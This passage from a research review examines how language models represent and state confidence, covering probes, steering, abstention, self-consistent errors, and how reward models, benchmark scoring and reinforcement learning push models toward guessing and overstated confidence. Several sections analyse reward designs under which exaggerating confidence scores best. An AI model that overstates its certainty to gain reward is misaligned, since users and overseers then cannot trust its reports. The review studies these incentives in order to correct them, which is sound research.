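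Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval from storage as the main route to the stated number, though probably not the only one. There is strong evidence that a usable signal exists before the request, but weaker evidence that retrieval is the main route, since patching recovered only part of the rating and blocking left most ratings unchanged. The signal at the line break also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Disabling the line break alone did little in Magistral, apparently because the written reasoning held the same information.

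The stored signal contains more than token confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Despite the extra information, Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

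### An accuracy signal the number doesn't follow

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy that models do not state. They had Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each attempt every question 50 times, and took the share of correct attempts as the model's true accuracy on that question. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores from a probe on activations at the end of the question, before any answer, correlated at 0.80 with this accuracy.

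They then asked the model how confident it was that it could solve each problem, without letting it solve any, and trained another probe to predict the stated number. To compare the directions of the two probes, they used cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Miao and Ungar found that it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and they conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

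The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token, so even two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Probes at right angles can also give correlated scores if the activations they use tend to vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they computed the directions by subtracting averages instead of fitting probes, the cosine reached +0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution.

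They call that reversal "reasoning contamination", a doubtful name. Their combined prompt asks for the number first and the solution second, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to cause the reversal.

Their method for correcting the stated number has two stages. First, the accuracy probe predicts how likely the model is to solve a problem, and this prediction becomes the target confidence. Second, the researchers steer the model while it states its confidence, using the steering strength α that should produce the target. They choose α from earlier measurements of the model's average stated confidence at each strength on other problems. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The table gives the results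 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| | Calibration error, unsteered | Calibration error, steered | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

These Brier scores aren't comparable with those in earlier tables because they compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of 50 attempts that were right, which removes most of the luck in a single answer. The improvement is still large, but it comes from the probe, which was trained on problems with known answers. A developer with access to the activations could display the probe's figure directly, an option the main comparison doesn't include.

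The gap between probes and stated confidence also appears in forecasting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events and two general models from the GLM family. In all three, probes were much better calibrated than the probabilities the models stated.

It is less clear whether such probes detect anything private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models reading the same question. On full test sets, the other models' activations usually predicted correctness about as well. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so signs of difficulty in one model help predict another's errors. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activations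 had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two models with at least 70 billion parameters predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own.

Miao and Ungar's calibration gains are in mathematics, and their probe uses activations from before the model answers, so the probe may largely measure how hard the problem is. That is useful for calibration, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when a particular answer is wrong.

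### Abstaining and catching errors

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Token confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, although stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

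The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B between low and high confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at one extreme and 7.0% at the other. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

This is less surprising given how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with questions on which the two were closer, so the direction included a leaning toward or away from abstaining from the start. The direction also seems only weakly linked to correctness. At the low-confidence extreme, the model answered only 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the other extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7%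 of those right, so declining most of the questions raised accuracy on the rest by only 5.5 percentage points.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the signal at the line break also helps a model catch mistakes. Gemma answered about 7,200 trivia questions, and the researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, about five out of six answers it rejected were wrong.

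Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted this better, with an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe at the line break was better still. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence was close to chance.

Patching also supports a causal role for the line break in error detection. Scrambling the answer almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break's activations recovered about 74% of that ability. But removing the line break's signal alone had no effect, so the model doesn't depend on it. The last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

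Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them separately whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Token confidence predicted both about equally well.

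An honest estimate of correctness could produce the same gap. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

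That test depends on how well token confidence measures the evidence for an answer. Token confidence is a poor measure in reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence did in four of seven comparisons. The claim that the extra information in stated confidence is unrelated to correctness is therefore strongest for models that answer directly.

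### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model may need practice to turn what it has computed into a good estimate. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of training. Part of this rise may come from a change in how the prediction was obtained, since the models stated a number before training and a probe supplied one afterward.

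Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. With M options of probability pᵢ, it is

Consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 97% if the 97% option is correct and 1% otherwise.

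On arithmetic questions similar to the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties absent from training, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model's confidence was high on many medical questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

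The pattern held across models and datasets. After training on arithmetic, models' stated confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this transferred to new subjects. It began to track accuracy later, and mostly on questions similar to the training ones. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can assess how settled its answer is on any question, but has to learn from examples which subjects it is good at.

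The models were small and answered without written reasoning, and after training they could predict accuracy but no longer answer questions. The result is still a reason for caution about probes trained and tested on the same kind of question, as Miao and Ungar's were for their calibration results. Such a probe could track accuracy well on competition mathematics but shift toward tracking consistency on unfamiliar subjects.

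### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues' measurements of stored confidence are compatible with Miao and Ungar's. A model can compute a signal about its answer, store it and later state it, even if the signal is a poor guide to accuracy. The studies also measured confidence at different moments. Kumaran and colleagues measured it at the line break after a finished answer, whereas Miao and Ungar's models rated problems they had not attempted. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence is usually somewhat better after answering than before, most clearly in mathematics.

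Kumaran's later study helps reconcile the two results. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.94, whether the model would later stand by that answer. A probe for correctness at the same place reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. The stored signal seems to reflect mainly how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which corresponds to accuracy to the extent that the answers the model favors are right.

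The disagreement is over interpretation. In their March paper, Kumaran and colleagues described stated confidence as "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation". That is hard to reconcile with stated confidence separating right from wrong answers no better than token probability does. Miao and Ungar's claim that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong is also too strong if another model's activations would predict the same errors.

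Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, also found that a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised the stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They studied cases in which the models had given a wrong answer with high confidence and became less confident when the researchers replaced it with the right one. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of ten such components with an average cut expected calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018, and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161.

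Nearly all of that gain came from removing miscalibration. The miscalibration part of a Brier score is at least the squared expected calibration error, which was 0.325 here, and the whole improvement was 0.334. These components seem to raise confidence overall without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. A stored signal could explain much of the variation between answers while later components inflate the stated confidence for all of them, but nobody has tested both explanations together in one model.

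### Errors the model makes every time

These results are most worrying for errors that a model makes consistently. If it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, a confidence signal that follows consistency or readiness to commit will be high, as it would be for a correct answer. Lowering all stated confidences by the same amount won't separate these errors from correct answers, because confidence in the correct answers falls too.

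*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard it is to find self-consistent errors, defined as those where 15 random samples all agreed with the model's original wrong answer. Across nine model sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be the kind that is hardest to detect from confidence.

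For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure based on agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC of a probe on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and then to 0.73 for self-consistent errors when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on a different set of questions. The probe's remaining success suggests that the activations contain some evidence about self-consistent errors. Yax and colleagues suggest that these errors may be undetectable from inside the model, which is probably too pessimistic for familiar kinds of question.

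Confidence measured from a model's internal signals can also rise without new evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed answers that stayed wrong through another turn of conversation. Confidence measured by a probe rose when the user merely persisted or confirmed the answer, in all 24 combinations tested. A monitor that reads activations could therefore assign higher confidence to a repeated error as a conversation goes on.

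Using a second model is more promising, because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues had another model read Llama 3.1 8B's answers and combined probes on both models, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Errors that both models learned from the same false source would still be hard to catch this way, and finding them requires evidence from outside the models.

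## How training creates overconfidence and how it can reduce it

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

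Post-training seems to cause much of the damage to token confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. They attribute the good calibration to the pretraining loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If scaling all the high probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training should already have made that change, so a fully pretrained model should have little overall bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

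A calibrated model still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues prove this by using the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Their result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / possible errors) − calibration gap

The misclassification rate is how often this classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and errors. An obscure person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, with no pattern to learn. The classifier can do little better than chance, so the model will usually produce a wrong date if it produces one at all. For facts of this kind, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

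A model could avoid such errors by writing "I don't know". Several features of post-training discourage this.

### Raters and reward models

In one common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four public datasets in which raters chose between answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore seem to have preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. The differences are small, however, and some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse in other ways.

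The same study tested a reward model trained on these collections. The researchers paired questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. None of the openings named a city, so the quality of the answers can't explain the differences in score. These were 2023 models, and newer reward models may behave differently.

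Reward models can be biased toward answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer. After preference training, language models also gave scores near the top of the scale more often than they had before.

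Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other scores the answer without its confidence statement and then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average reward)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score and s is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets 2.8 at 90% stated confidence and 1.2 at 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

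Both methods lowered calibration error on six question sets compared with ordinary preference training. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, the retrained reward model cut the error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. But the adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model always maximizes it by stating 0% or 100%, even when its honest estimate is 70%.

### Tests that reward guessing

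Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the expected score for answering is p, the probability that the answer is correct. This is higher than the zero for abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being correct. On 100 four-option questions, a model that can answer 60 correctly and guesses the rest will score about 70, but it would score 60 if it abstained on the rest. If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing on those 40 questions will produce about 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a total score of about 40.

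With a penalty, answering pays only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To set this threshold at t, the examiner chooses

c = t/(1 − t)

because c/(1 + c) then equals t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten well-known benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth may have given abstaining less credit than a fair answer containing false statements. The paper concludes that adding more tests for false statements won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. It proposes that existing benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. The same model can then do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining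 when it is below. If the threshold isn't stated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher could depend on a penalty that neither was told about.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what a developer who wanted the highest scores would do. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much benchmarks influence training. The argument also explains why models guess instead of abstaining better than it explains why they overstate their confidence. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "1912, 30% sure" the same score as "1912, 99% sure", so a model could guess on every question and still state its chances of being right accurately.

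### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers. A typical method samples a group of responses to each problem, scores right ones 1 and wrong ones 0, and makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

This reward encourages a model to settle on one answer even when it has good reason to doubt it. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chances is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so training favors it, but its token confidence is close to 100%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and saw its average token confidence rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

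Stated confidence differs because a reward for correctness does not depend on it. Two papers measured stated confidence before and after training: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In the table, document questions are from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs.

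| Model and training subject | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, document questions | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |

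Calibration error on the training subject fell in all three cases, probably because stated confidence was already very high and accuracy moved closer to it. Ma and colleagues also found that calibration error fell in mathematics, from 0.435 to 0.372. On other subjects, it rose each time. The common claim that this kind of training makes models overconfident is therefore well supported for token confidence, but for stated confidence it holds mainly outside the training subject, where the increases are modest. Part of the change in the Qwen2.5 figures may come from the prompt, since Damani and colleagues asked for the confidence number differently before and after training.

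### A reward for correctness and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the correctness reward minus the Brier score for that answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

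If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)²

The model's best report is q = p, which makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest report of 80% gets an average reward of 0.64, and an honest report of 50% gets 0.25.

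The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The correctness term isn't enough if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence gets 0. Making the correctness term larger by any fixed amount doesn't fully solve this, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

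The researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to estimate whether answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward were right.

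| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other sets, accuracy | Six other sets, calibration error | Six other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

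The new reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and generalized to other subjects better than the classifier did. But most of the gain on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence overall. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and stating 62% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.24. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the reward cut calibration error in that subject from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier matched that and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

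The prompt also told the model to analyze its doubts before giving a confidence score. Without that analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to a model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward.

### Training on confidence labels

Developers can also teach a model to state its confidence through supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Nobody knows the right percentage for a single answer, so earlier methods used substitutes, such as the model's average accuracy on similar questions or how often its sampled answers agreed.

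ConfTuner needs only a right-or-wrong verdict on each answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then read off the probability qᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its stated confidence from the probabilities it assigns. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to stating 90 and 10% to stating 20. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.733, and training moves probability from 90 toward 20.

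If the answer is right with probability η, the expected loss is

η(1 − η) + Σᵢ qᵢ (η − i/100)²

The model can reduce only the second term, and it does so by putting all its probability on the number closest to η. With η = 0.667, that number is 67.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets, which cover trivia, grade-school math, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

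| | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The method did better on average than two earlier ones, SaySelf and LACIE, which had calibration errors of 0.249 and 0.239 with Llama. But the benefit varies a lot by model. After training, Qwen's error was still 0.42 on HotpotQA itself, and its error on grade-school mathematics hardly changed.

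A Llama model trained with ConfTuner also estimated whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Its average calibration error was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. With 8 billion parameters, the Llama model is unlikely to know more than GPT-4o, so it has probably learned which questions tend to be hard. That fits the earlier finding that models can often predict one another's errors about as well as their own.

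Training a model on confidence labels can change how it answers as well as the confidence it states. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these labels alone led a model to write longer answers and check its work when its confidence was low, although the training data contained no examples of such checking. Both accuracy and calibration improved on their mathematics and science tests.

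### A preregistered failure

A poor choice of training examples can ruin training on confidence labels. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in a single answer the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from how well ten sampled answers agree. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and was right on 57.2%.

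Cacioli sampled ten answers from a model to each of 2,000 questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. After training, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the plan's criteria for stopping the project.

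The filter had removed nearly all the low labels. The model was right in all ten samples on 48% of the questions and in none on 36%. Removing the second group left almost every label near 95%, so the model had very few examples of when to be unsure.

In an exploratory test, Cacioli trained again on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same labels in shuffled order stayed at chance. But the retrained model stated almost no confidence levels other than 95% and 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and on 22.3% of those it marked 5%. Those figures give a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

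The method is better understood as teaching the model which questions it tends to get right than as compressing agreement among samples, which is how Cacioli describes it. Agreement on its own had an AUROC of 0.999, but that figure is misleading because the labels count right answers, which requires an answer key. Plain agreement would have given a high label to any wrong answer that the model repeated every time.

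On the MMLU exam, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The answer format changed at the same time, and Cacioli used a different program to read the answers. The model is unlikely to have learned enough from 2,000 trivia questions to explain a gain that large.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

A single reward for correctness and confidence applies to the whole response, so a badly chosen number can make the model less likely to repeat good reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore split each response in two. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the ordinary correctness reward, and the tokens of the confidence statement get

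−|q − target|

The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of right answers in the group of sampled responses. That share is a steadier guide to how hard the question is than a single result.

They also offer a proof that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, making right answers more common raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. But the calibration part of the proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed, and a rise in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the proof's setting, a small step in the direction that raises accuracy fastest never raises average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, so it can't make overconfidence worse. The case for separating the two goals therefore has to rest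 on experiments rather than on this proof.

Separate rewards did better than a combined reward in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. On five sets of competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B trained with separate rewards was right 60.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. When Ma and colleagues merged the two rewards within their own method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their method with separate rewards had 31.4% accuracy and the combined reward of Damani and colleagues had 26.7%, with nearly equal calibration errors.

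Other researchers haven't found that the combined reward reduces accuracy much. Damani and colleagues' model lost less than one percentage point on the subjects it was trained on. In tests by Wang and colleagues on eight mathematics sets, accuracy was 65.3% with the combined reward, 64.7% with separate rewards and 64.2% with a reward for correctness alone. A loss on very hard problems would make some sense, because the combined reward depends on p², where p is the chance of success, and p² rises slowly when p is small. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the combined reward but 0.10 to the correctness-only reward.

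Like the unsquared penalty described earlier, the reward for the confidence statement encourages exaggeration. Suppose the model is right in 70% of its attempts at a question but can't tell which ones. With equal weights, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. The expected distance from the target is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.15 if it states 85%, so it does best by overstating its confidence.

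### Confidence habits that survive training

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence numbers that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three reasoning models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. They call this initial distribution of stated confidence the model's confidence prior.

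If the model writes the number i with probability πᵢ, training changes its preference for that number at a rate of

πᵢ × (expected reward for i − average expected reward)

The probability of a confidence number the model rarely states therefore changes very slowly, even if that number would earn a much higher reward than the usual ones. In practice the problem is worse, because training uses only a few samples. With eight responses per question, a number with a probability of 0.1% will appear on fewer than one question in a hundred. ConfTuner's loss also changes the probabilities of rare numbers slowly, but it includes every number at every step.

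When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly moved probability among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on confidence labels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). On a question with a 70% success rate, right answers get 85% and wrong ones 35%. Because 61% of the labels were 0% or 100%, they drew equal numbers of examples for each label value. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, which addresses the concern behind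 Cacioli's filter and keeps the low labels.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects, mostly general knowledge and reading.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, calibration error | Mathematics, AUROC | Other subjects, calibration error | Other subjects, AUROC | Other subjects, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
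| Labels only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| Combined reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| Labels, then combined reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |
| Separate rewards | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 | 0.329 |
| Labels, then separate rewards | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 | 0.217 |

Label training improved both reward methods on every measure in the table, as it did for three other methods that Wang and colleagues tested, and it did not lower average accuracy. Label training alone made the model worse at separating right from wrong answers outside mathematics, so the reinforcement learning still helped.

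The last column is less encouraging. The models were right on about 45% of the questions outside mathematics, and stating 45% every time would have scored about 0.25. Both reward methods did worse than that without label training, and only 0.02 to 0.03 better with it. A model wouldn't know its accuracy on an unfamiliar subject in advance, so avoiding gross overconfidence there is still useful. But for models of this size, training on mathematics has done little to show which particular answers on other subjects deserve trust.

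## Confidence expressed in words and how readers take it

Researchers asked for most of the percentages discussed so far. In ordinary use, a chatbot conveys confidence through its wording. For example, readers usually take "the capital is Canberra" as more confident than "I think the capital is Canberra".

### Two standards for a hedge

Researchers compare a hedge either with the chance that the answer is right or with the model's own uncertainty, which they usually estimate from agreement among repeated samples. They call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty.

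Suppose a model answers 100 questions about countries whose capital isn't the largest city. For each question, it gives the same answer in all 20 samples, but only 30 of its 100 answers are right. When asked about Australia, it writes "The capital is Sydney." This wording is faithful because the model never gives any other answer, but it fails the accuracy standard because only 30% of such answers are right. "It might be Sydney" would better reflect the 30% accuracy but would misrepresent how consistently the model gives that answer.

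In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues call such answers "stably wrong". They trained models to state a percentage that mixes the two standards. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the target is 25%, and if all ten give different wrong answers, it is 0%. By the accuracy standard, both targets should be 0%. With Llama 3 8B, the calibration error was 0.075 with the mixed target and 0.102 when the target was the share of correct samples. But mixing the standards also changed the targets for questions the model sometimes got right, so the result doesn't show that giving credit for consistent errors helps.

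The accuracy standard matters most to someone deciding whether to act on an answer. Faithfulness is still useful because researchers can check it without an answer key, and because readers miss a warning when a model's wording doesn't reflect its uncertainty.

### Measuring whether the words match the model

To score a hedge for accuracy, a researcher converts it to a number and treats it like any other percentage. Measuring faithfulness takes more steps. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each answer into separate claims and rate how decisively the answer worded each one, from 0 to 1. They then sampled 20 more answers to the same question, and the judge checked how many supported each claim. For N claims,

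Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

where confidence is the share of samples that support the claim. Their example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. If the judge rates the decisiveness at 1 and 0.5, and the samples support the claims 100% and 90% of the time, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.8.

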